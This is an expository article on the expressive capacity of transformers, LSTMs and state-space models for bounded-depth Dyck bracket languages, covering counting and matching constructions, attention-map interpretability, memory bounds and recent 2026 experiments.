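On 16 languages with up to 128 bracket types and nesting depths up to 15, the transformers scored above 94 percent on longer strings. The LSTMs stayed below 80 percent on the three hardest languages, where both kinds of network were at most 50 wide. The transformers' advantage is in width per symbol, not total memory.

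The success of two layers at D = 10 is evidence against matching. If opening and closing are equally likely in the training data whenever both are legal, two rounds of matching find the right partner for only about 73 percent of closing brackets, because the rest come after completed pairs of level 2 or higher. Guessing among eight types for the rest would raise the score to about 77 percent, well below what the two-layer networks achieved. They must have used a method that doesn't need more layers as the level increases. Counting is one such method, but there are others.

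### Cancelling brackets by addition

Even if layer one computes depth, layer two does not have to look up a particular bracket. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* describes a two-layer network that generates Dyck-(k,D) at every length even though its attention heads weight all visible positions equally.

The second layer of this network gives each combination of bracket type and depth its own direction in space. An opening bracket contributes a vector in that direction, and its partner contributes the opposite vector. After `([()]`, the contributions are:

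| Bracket | Contribution |
|---|---|
| `(` | + (round, 1) |
| `[` | + (square, 2) |
| `(` | + (round, 3) |
| `)` | − (round, 3) |
| `]` | − (square, 2) |
| Sum | + (round, 1) |

Only the unclosed bracket is left. The head returns the sum divided by 6, which includes a start token that contributes nothing to the sum, and layer normalization removes the factor of 1/6. The feed-forward network then reads the type stored for the current depth.

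A probe could distinguish this network from one with a lookup head. After `([()`, the first `(` and the `[` are still open. The summing head's output contains both types, while a lookup head retrieves only the `[` at the top of the stack. The summing network needs more directions to do this, 80 for Dyck-(8,10), while the lookup head needs three type bits.

Equal weights are only one way to make pairs cancel. The paper's balance condition describes the others. Write s(q, x) for the score that a closing bracket at position q gives to a bracket x. For every matching pair of an opening bracket a and a closing bracket b, the difference

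s(q, a) − s(q, b)

must be the same for every q. (The condition concerns only closing brackets at q because, right after an opening bracket, the next closing bracket has to match it.)

Suppose one position gives an opening bracket a score of 1.0 and its partner 0.3, and another position gives them 5.0 and 4.3. Softmax weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so in both cases the opening bracket gets e^0.7, or about 2.01, times as much weight as its partner. If the partner's value vector points the opposite way and is 2.01 times as long, their contributions cancel at both positions. If the score difference varied between positions, no fixed pair of value vectors could cancel every time.

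The condition does not restrict how a head divides its weight between different pairs. A head may give more weight to one bracket type or one depth, or weight all pairs equally, so correct networks can have very different attention maps.

### Why the pairs have to cancel

The paper proves the balance condition for two-layer networks with a "minimal" first layer, meaning one whose output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. Like the pumping lemma for regular languages, the proof repeats part of a string. It starts with a prefix that ends in a closing bracket and has at least one bracket still open, then inserts the same matching pair β times. Each copy adds the same vector u to the attention output before normalization. If u is not zero, the normalized output approaches the direction of u as β grows, whichever bracket is open. The correct prediction depends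 on that bracket, so the network eventually fails. A network that is optimal at every length therefore has u = 0 for every pair.

With strings of limited length, the pairs need to cancel only approximately. Suppose the unclosed bracket contributes a vector of length 1 and every completed pair leaves a remainder of 0.01 in some other direction. After 14 pairs, the most that fit into a training string of 28 symbols, the remainders add up to 0.14 and do little harm. After 225 pairs they add up to 2.25 and outweigh the unclosed bracket's contribution. The paper proves that the remainder per pair can be at most proportional to 1/N in networks that are close enough to optimal on strings of length N. But for Dyck-(2,4) the theorem starts at N = 33 and requires a loss below about 10⁻³⁹, so it describes an ideal limit rather than any trained network.

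The theorems also apply less to the counting design than they may seem to. Its lookup head violates the balance condition, but the head's scores include the position j/n, which a minimal first layer leaves out. Without positions, a head can't single out the unclosed bracket. In `()([]`, both round opening brackets have depth 1, so they have identical vectors after a minimal first layer and must receive equal attention from the last position, although only the second is still open. A network with a minimal first layer must therefore let closed pairs cancel.

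The exact solution with equal weights also depends on where the network applies normalization. The paper's networks normalize the attention output before the residual connection adds the earlier vector. In the standard version that the paper considers, normalization comes after that addition. The balanced attention output then shrinks as the string grows while the earlier vector stays the same size, so the solution is no longer guaranteed to work for all lengths.

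### Attention maps from different runs

To see which solutions training tends to produce, the researchers trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All the networks reached at least 97 percent accuracy on closing brackets at those lengths. Most of the networks' attention maps did not show the pattern that Ebrahimi and colleagues had seen.

The paper measures how much the second-layer maps differ between runs by adding up the squared differences of all attention weights. On one prefix of 16 brackets, the averages over 40 random starting points were:

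| Networks | Average difference between two runs |
|---|---|
| One number as position encoding | 2.20 |
| No position encoding | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer, separate code for each type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention weights, for comparison | 2.85 |

Ordinary training produced attention maps that differed almost as much as random ones. Fixing the first layer made the maps far more alike across runs with the same code, but changing the code or the learning rate still changed the map. One of the codes was Yao and colleagues' depth vector. Even when the first layer supplied the first half of the counting design, training did not reliably add the second half.

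A larger set of runs covered four languages and networks with two or three layers. The random baseline for differences between attention maps was 3.33. Between runs, first-layer maps differed by only 0.05 to 0.23, second-layer maps by 5 to 9, and third-layer maps by about 24 to 26. Values rise above the baseline when heads concentrate on a few positions that differ from run to run. In the three-layer networks, first-layer attention was also close to uniform, which the counting design uses to compute depth. These networks may well have counted in their first layer and then diverged in later layers. The maps alone aren't enough to confirm this, because a head with equal weights could be averaging anything.

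An attention map that looks meaningful can also mislead. The researchers separately trained a four-layer network to copy bracket strings, a task in which each output depends only on the symbol at the same position. Some heads attended almost exclusively to closing brackets. This pattern doesn't help with copying, which the network could do by passing each symbol through its residual connections, but someone looking for a bracket algorithm might mistake the pattern for part of one.

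An attention map with all its weight on the last unclosed bracket suggests a lookup, but finding out whether the output depends on that head requires disturbing it. The model may still use an orderly algorithm if this pattern is missing, since the summing network is exact even though its map shows no structure.

The researchers also used the balance condition to influence what a network learns. They put a block of nested, completed pairs in front of a string and penalized the network if its predictions for the rest changed. On strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length, networks trained with this penalty were more accurate, and their pairs cancelled better. Among networks trained without it, those whose pairs cancelled less well were also less accurate on longer strings. That relation disappeared when the training data consisted of unfinished strings, so balance is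 a poor general predictor of which networks will handle longer strings. The penalty still helped with that training data.

### The pruning argument

Interpreting weight matrices one at a time is no more reliable than interpreting attention maps. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* proves this using pruning, which sets some weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

For any target network of L layers whose weight matrices are not too large, the theorem states that a wide enough random network with 4L layers almost certainly contains a pruned version that closely approximates the target. Two random layers have enough spare weights to approximate one target layer, so approximating all L takes 2L layers. In the proof, pruning makes the other 2L layers pass their input through nearly unchanged.

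These pass-through layers can be anywhere in the stack. The proof can therefore place any single weight matrix of the random network in a part that does nothing specific to the target function. The pruned networks for two targets that compute entirely different functions can then share this matrix, so inspecting it cannot show which function the network computes.

The argument is about deliberately pruned random networks and gives no estimate of how often training leads to such a case. It also concerns one matrix in isolation, and the paper explicitly allows for methods that trace a computation through the whole network. Swapping depth codes, as in the `([()]` example, would be one such method, but none of the bracket experiments in this section includes it, so the evidence for either mechanism is still indirect.

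### Bounded and unbounded nesting in 2026

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do against networks trained on 19 tasks. For brackets they used a strict form of generation, in which the network must give the exact set of legal next symbols after every prefix, and a string counts as correct only if every set is right. They avoided recognition because it needs invalid examples, and it is hard to choose ones that the network can't detect with a shortcut.

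Their first experiment used networks with four layers, a width of 256 and four heads. For each size from 8 to 256 bracket pairs, they trained separate networks on training sets of 256 to 65,536 strings and tested them on new strings of the same size. They counted a size as solved if, for some amount of training data, at least one of five runs got 90 percent of the strings right. This criterion is strict because a string of 256 pairs requires 513 predictions, each of which would have to be right about 99.98 percent of the time if errors were independent.

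With a nesting limit of 4, the networks solved every size, for both one and two bracket types. Without a limit, they solved only sizes up to 64 pairs. The largest nesting depth in a random string of n pairs is around √(πn), which is 14 at 64 pairs and 28 at 256. Four layers that each resolved one level could not handle strings nested 14 deep, so these networks, like the two-layer ones of 2021, must have worked differently. The result for a limit of 4 doesn't rule out that method, because a matching generator for D = 4 also has four layers.

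The second experiment trained networks on strings of 8 to 32 pairs and tested them on up to 256. It covered 27 combinations of three network sizes and nine position encodings, with five runs each. With a nesting limit of 4, no run stayed above 90 percent up to 256 pairs. Oddly, one run did so on Dyck-1 without a limit. Its network had four layers, a start token and no position encoding.

A likely reason is that unlimited nesting makes the one-type task simpler. In Dyck-1, an opening bracket is always legal, so the network only has to detect whether the depth is zero. With a limit of 4, it must also distinguish depth 3 from depth 4, where no further bracket may open. A counting head returns d/i, the depth divided by the position. At depth zero this value is always zero, but the threshold between 3/i and 4/i changes with position. Altabaa and colleagues link this success to the C-RASP program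 for Dyck-1, but they did not examine whether the network had learned that program.

These failures do not contradict the 2021 results. Yao and colleagues doubled the length of the strings, while Altabaa and colleagues multiplied it by eight and did not include an encoding that gives each position a single number. The two groups also scored their networks differently. Even a network that gets 99.9 percent of closing brackets right would get all 700 in a 1,400-symbol string right only about half the time.

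### Normalization and longer strings

The benefit of normalizing after each block appeared across a wide range of training settings. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, first released in October 2025, reports results from 100 two-layer networks with four heads and a width of 64, trained on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 symbols. The researchers drew the training settings at random for each run, including the peak learning rate (0.00001 to 0.01), the small constant inside the normalization (10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴), weight decay, gradient clipping and the optimizer's averaging rates.

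Within this variety, the paper compared four placements of the normalization, scoring each by the total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next symbol. This distance is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a completely wrong one. Normalizing both before and after each block also did better on longer strings than normalizing only before. Using a running average of the weights improved the best scores a little further.

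These results fit the counting design and the summing network equally well, because both need normalization to undo the shrinkage that averaging causes. The paper compares the predictions of its bracket networks but does not examine their attention, so its results cannot show which of the two designs the networks resemble.

### Pretrained language models

Altabaa and colleagues gave the same bracket task to five pretrained language models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt explained the rules and included three solved examples. The models had to answer without intermediate reasoning. None solved any of the bracket languages at 128 pairs, with or without a nesting limit, though Gemini was not tested on the two-type languages with a limit. When allowed to reason, GPT-5 solved most of the other tasks but not the bracket task.

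The format makes the result hard to interpret. For 128 pairs, a model has to write 257 lists of legal symbols, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Altabaa and colleagues suspect this is why GPT-5 failed with reasoning turned on. A model also runs once for every token it writes, so the test doesn't measure what a fixed number of layers can do in a single pass. By late 2026, much stronger models had replaced all five.

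### What existence proofs leave open

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't establish whether training would find them or how many examples that would take. The C-RASP programs for Dyck-(k,D) show that one soft-attention network can handle all lengths. But Altabaa and colleagues did 135 training runs on each of the languages with a depth limit of 4, and none produced a network that worked even up to 256 pairs.

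PARITY is a more extreme case. Chiang and Cholak's construction recognizes it with two soft-attention layers, but the four-layer networks that Altabaa and colleagues trained on 8-bit strings got only 50 to 59 percent of their training examples right, hardly better than guessing.

Lower bounds carry over to training, since no training method can find weights that don't exist. Consistent with this, Altabaa and colleagues found that theories were more reliable when they predicted failure than when they predicted success. But a failed run does not prove that a task is impossible. For example, their networks could not learn to say whether a graph contains a given connection when training gave them one answer per graph. Most of the difficulty went away when the researchers put the question first and marked, for each connection in the list, whether it was the one in question.

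Bracket generators automatically get feedback at every prefix, because each prefix has its own correct answer. A recognizer that learns from one yes-or-no label per string gets far less feedback. The successful two-layer recognizers of Bhattamishra and colleagues had up to 16 million training examples, while the generators of Altabaa and colleagues had at most 65,536.

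## What the results say about encoding hierarchy

A program that checks nested brackets normally uses a stack, but neither transformer design has one. The matching design shortens the string level by level, and the counting design labels each bracket with its depth and uses the label as an address. Both rely on attention, which can read any earlier symbol, whereas a recurrent network has to keep everything about the prefix that later symbols might depend on in its memory vector.

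### Holding the stack in one vector

Hewitt and colleagues fit a stack into that vector. One of their two constructions uses an LSTM, which controls its memory with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the memory entries. They divide the memory into D slots, with the outermost open bracket in slot 1. At an opening bracket, the input gate is 1 only at the first empty slot, so the bracket's code is stored there. At a closing bracket, the forget gate is 0 at the last filled slot, which erases that slot. The output gate hides every filled slot except the last, and the network uses that slot to determine which closing bracket is legal next.

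For k = 8, each slot takes 8 units. Three hold the type bits and three their opposites. Without the opposites, a test for the code 001 would also succeed on 011. The other two units are always 1 in a filled slot, and the output layer uses them to adjust its scores. Ten slots take 80 units. A simpler code with one unit per bracket type would also take 80, so the binary code saves units only with more types. With 128 types, it takes 200 units instead of 1,280.

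The simple recurrent network needs twice as many units because it has no gates and multiplies its memory by the same matrix at every step. It computes two versions of the new stack at each step, one with a bracket added and one with a bracket removed, and the input symbol erases the wrong one.

No recurrent network can do much better. Ten opening brackets of eight types can form 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ different stacks, and the memory has to distinguish them all, just as the automaton needs a separate state for each. It must therefore hold at least 30 bits, however cleverly the network updates it. In general, d units of p bits can be enough only if

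d · p ≥ D · log₂ k

The LSTM's 80 on-off units are within a factor of three of this minimum.

### Depth labels in a recurrent network

A recurrent network can also use depth labels instead of a stack. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, prove this for state-space models, recurrent networks whose memory update is simple enough to compute for many positions in parallel. Mamba is a well-known example. Each layer updates every entry of its memory h by

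hₜ = A(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

A and B depend on the layer's current input x but not on its memory, so the layer can't look for the first empty slot as the LSTM does. Sarrof and colleagues' construction uses two layers instead. The first adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing bracket, which gives the depth. The second has one slot for each depth and overwrites it whenever an opening bracket arrives at that depth. For `([])` with D = 2, the two kinds of memory develop like this, with the slot that the state-space model reads in bold:

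| Symbol | LSTM slots | Depth | State-space slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(`, empty | 1 | **`(`**, empty |
| `[` | `(`, `[` | 2 | `(`, **`[`** |
| `]` | `(`, empty | 1 | **`(`**, `[` |
| `)` | empty, empty | 0 | `(`, `[` |

After `]`, the second state-space slot still holds a bracket that has already closed. This does no harm, because the depth is 1 and the network reads the first slot.

Depth labels reduce the width a transformer needs because each label points to a token that the network stores anyway. The memory is still of order D log k, as the lower bound requires, so the labels alone do not save memory.

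Sarrof and colleagues also trained Mamba on Dyck-(8,10). With two layers, it was nearly perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400 symbols, twice the training length. They did not examine whether the model had learned their construction.

### Memory for eight bracket types and ten levels

For k = 8 and D = 10, the constructions store these amounts:

| Network | Numbers per symbol | Numbers after 1,000 symbols | Precision |
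|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | one shared vector | 160 | fixed |
| LSTM | one shared vector | 80 | fixed |
| Matching recognizer, 11 layers | 19 × 11 = 209 | 209,000 | O(log n) bits |
| Counting generator, 2 layers | 15 × 2 = 30 | 30,000 | O(log n) bits |

Yao and colleagues say the counting design has a memory advantage over recurrent networks because they count the numbers stored per token in each layer, 15 here against 80 for the LSTM. They name precision and running time as the drawbacks. In total storage, however, the LSTM has the advantage. Even a version of the counting design that kept only what the lookup head reads would store 8 numbers per symbol and reach the LSTM's 80 after ten symbols.

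The 30-bit minimum also applies to the transformer. After ten opening brackets, it has stored ten tokens with three type bits each, which is exactly 30 bits. But it never discards anything, so a million `()` pairs fill its memory with brackets that no longer matter.

Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that it is fair to compare a network that keeps n vectors with one that keeps a single vector, because researchers usually compare language models with the same number of parameters, such as a transformer and a state-space model with 7 billion each. By that standard, the narrow transformer has an advantage, because a square weight matrix has 225 entries at width 15 and 6,400 at width 80. For someone running the model on long inputs, total storage may matter more.

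The stored tokens are also useful for other tasks, such as index lookup, in which a network reads N symbols and then a position number, and has to report the symbol at that position. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a recurrent network with p-bit units needs at least N/p of them, which is 6,250 for 100,000 symbols and 16-bit units. A one-layer transformer can do the task with width O(log N). A stack is a short summary of everything that matters in a bracket string, but index lookup has no such summary because any symbol might be requested.

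### What happens beyond the limit

| | Stack in one vector | Reduction by layers | Depth label as address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the structure | D slots of the current memory | matched bits at all positions | original tokens, found by depth |
| What grows with D | length of the vector | number of layers | size of the weights, precision of the labels |
| Effect of exceeding D | a bracket disappears | outer pairs stay unmatched | lookups go to the wrong depth |

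The constructions lose different brackets when the stack is full. With D = 2 and the input `([(`, the LSTM has no empty slot for the third bracket, so it drops that bracket and predicts `]` next. The simple recurrent network puts the newest bracket in its first slot and pushes the others down, so the outermost one is lost. It then handles `)` and `]` correctly, but treats the string as complete although the first `(` is still open.

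Depth labels fail in another way, because the counting generator's labels are distinct only up to depth D + 1. With D = 10, a position at depth 20 has a dot product of 0.93 with the label for depth 12 but only 0.86 with its own label, so the lookup head attends to the wrong bracket. The counting recognizer avoids this by clipping the depth and marking an error.

None of these failures makes a generator incorrect, because the prefix is already outside the language. They matter if someone hopes a network built for ten levels will work reasonably well on eleven.

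### Nesting in natural language

The case for a depth limit comes from center-embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another. In "The report that the editor whom readers trusted rejected was accurate", three subjects still lack verbs after "readers". The verbs then come in reverse order, like closing brackets. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2007 study by the linguist Fred Karlsson, among others, for the finding that center-embedding rarely goes deeper than three.

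This limit does not apply to all embedded clauses. "Ann said that Bo thought that Cy knew that it was raining" can continue indefinitely, but each clause comes at the end of the previous one, so the reader never has to return to an unfinished clause. Yao and colleagues add that conversation and narrative can nest more deeply than single sentences, though they expect a fairly small limit there too.

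If three levels of nesting are enough, an LSTM needs little memory. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that it needs 150 units for 100,000 bracket types and D = 3, while a construction with one unit per automaton state would need about 10²⁰.

The main objection is that Dyck-(k,D) is regular. Its automaton treats every stack as a separate, unrelated state, so a network could succeed without representing nesting. Success up to depth D also does not show that the network has learned a rule that would continue to work at D + 1.

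Hewitt and colleagues reply that people have finite memory too. They propose studying how a network organizes its memory, because the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of grammar they need, puts all finite-memory languages in one class. Their experiments give some evidence that this organization matters. They trained LSTMs with only as many units as the theory prescribes, and error rates on closing brackets fell below 1 in 10,000 on strings up to twice the training length. With k = 128 bracket types and a maximum depth of D = 5, there are about 34 billion full stacks. Training on 20 million symbols can include at most 0.06 percent of them, so the networks cannot have memorized each stack separately.

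Knowing that a language is regular also doesn't help much in predicting how hard it is for a particular network. Sarrof and colleagues prove that state-space models with finite precision and nonnegative gates, such as Mamba, can handle every star-free language, including Dyck-(8,10), but cannot recognize PARITY, even though an automaton for PARITY needs only two states and one for Dyck-(8,10) needs more than a billion.

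These replies show that a network can represent bounded nesting compactly, but not that it has learned unbounded recursion. Someone who believes human grammar is recursive can distinguish the rule from the memory available to apply it. A reader who gets lost in a deeply nested sentence can work it out with pencil and paper, without learning any new grammar. For a network, the question is whether deeper nesting requires a new rule or only more of the same resource.

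The constructions can handle deeper strings with more of the same resource. The first D layers of the matching design are identical, so repeating that layer more times would be enough. The LSTM needs more slots, and the counting generator needs n in place of D. There is no guarantee that a trained network can be extended this way, and tests within its depth limit can't show whether it can. A more informative test would add slots or repeat layers without retraining and then try deeper strings.

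### Grammars without visible brackets

Brackets are unusually easy to parse because each one changes the depth by exactly 1, and its type determines which type of bracket can match it. Words rarely mark the beginning and end of a phrase so clearly.

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs transformers for grammars without such markers. In these grammars, every branch of a sentence's tree has exactly d steps from the start symbol to a word, no symbol can contain itself, and all rules for a given symbol have the same number of parts. The transformer finds the legal next words using d layers with attention, followed by 5d + 7 feed-forward layers, so for d = 4 it uses 4 layers with attention and 27 feed-forward layers.

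The construction handles each tree shape (the tree without its labels) separately. The shape determines which positions belong to which phrase, so the attention weights can depend on position alone. In each layer, one head per shape gathers the parts of a phrase, and the feed-forward network looks up the matching rule and records the phrase's symbol. The next layer combines these symbols into larger phrases, much as the matching design works outwards from the innermost brackets. The additional feed-forward layers then work back down the tree to find which words can come next.

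These layers have at most 4cBM² neurons each, where c is the number of tree shapes, B the largest number of parts in a rule, and M the largest number of rules at any level. The factor c can be enormous. If every rule has two parts, there is only one shape. But suppose the start symbol has three parts and every symbol below it can have either two or three:

| Grammar depth d | Tree shapes |
|---|---|
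| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,728 |
| 4 | about 6.6 billion |

Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not tight for real collections of parsed sentences. Their result is most useful for grammars with few shapes but many possible sentences. For these, it avoids the exponential growth in states that an automaton would need, and the number of layers depends on the grammar's depth rather than sentence length.

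The theorem shows that level-by-level reduction works for rules other than bracket matching, but it does not cover Dyck-(k,D). The theorem's grammars produce only finite languages, whereas a Dyck-(k,D) string may have any number of bracket pairs side by side, which gives infinitely many tree shapes. Depth labels are harder to extend because they rely on each symbol changing the depth by a known amount.

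Some evidence suggests that trained networks also build phrases in this way. Nandakumar and colleagues point to experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained 12-layer transformers on artificial grammars with strings of up to 729 symbols. The networks generated nearly perfect strings, and linear probes could recover the phrase symbols from the networks' vectors.

### Whether deeper nesting needs more layers

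The construction for grammars uses more layers as the depth grows, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume that deeper nesting does require more layers. They study models that write out a search for a solution, including dead ends. Moving down a branch corresponds to an opening bracket and backtracking to its closing partner, so the depth of the search tree corresponds to nesting depth. They assume that a network with L layers can resolve backtracking only up to depth αL, for some constant α, and does no better than guessing beyond it.

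They are motivated by Hahn's theorem, but it concerns long strings with unlimited nesting and does not relate the number of layers to a particular depth. The assumption that deeper nesting needs more layers does hold, at any precision, for hard attention with strict masks and no position encodings, where the minimum for depth D is exactly D + 1 layers.

Two or three layers are enough for the depth-label design at every D, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' assumption for transformers with layer normalization, O(log n) bits of precision, and either averaging hard attention or sharpened soft attention. The design's generator needs no depth limit if it receives n. The transformers that Zhang and colleagues study use soft attention with position encodings, so the hard-attention result does not justify their assumption. With soft attention, fixed precision throughout and no position encodings,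 extra layers do not help even for D = 2.

Precision can still limit the depth-label design. For D = 20, the labels for depths 0 and 1 have a dot product of about 0.9989. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has no value between 0.9961 and 1, so a network that rounded its scores to this format would confuse the two depths. This design would need more bits to separate them, rather than more layers.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't establish the assumption either. The researchers trained 54 transformers on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. All the networks scored below a theoretical ceiling, but they had fitted that ceiling to the same networks. The best scores with 12, 24 and 48 layers were within one percentage point of each other.

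In a separate test, they gave eight language models tasks with tool calls nested eight levels deep. Accuracy was between 1 and 15 percent when a model handled all the levels in one call, and between 43 and 99 percent when each call handled only one level. Deep nesting was clearly difficult for these models, but each had the same number of layers in both conditions, so the test can't show that too few layers caused the difficulty. Testing that requires varying the number of layers while keeping the nesting depth fixed, as Yao and colleagues did for brackets.
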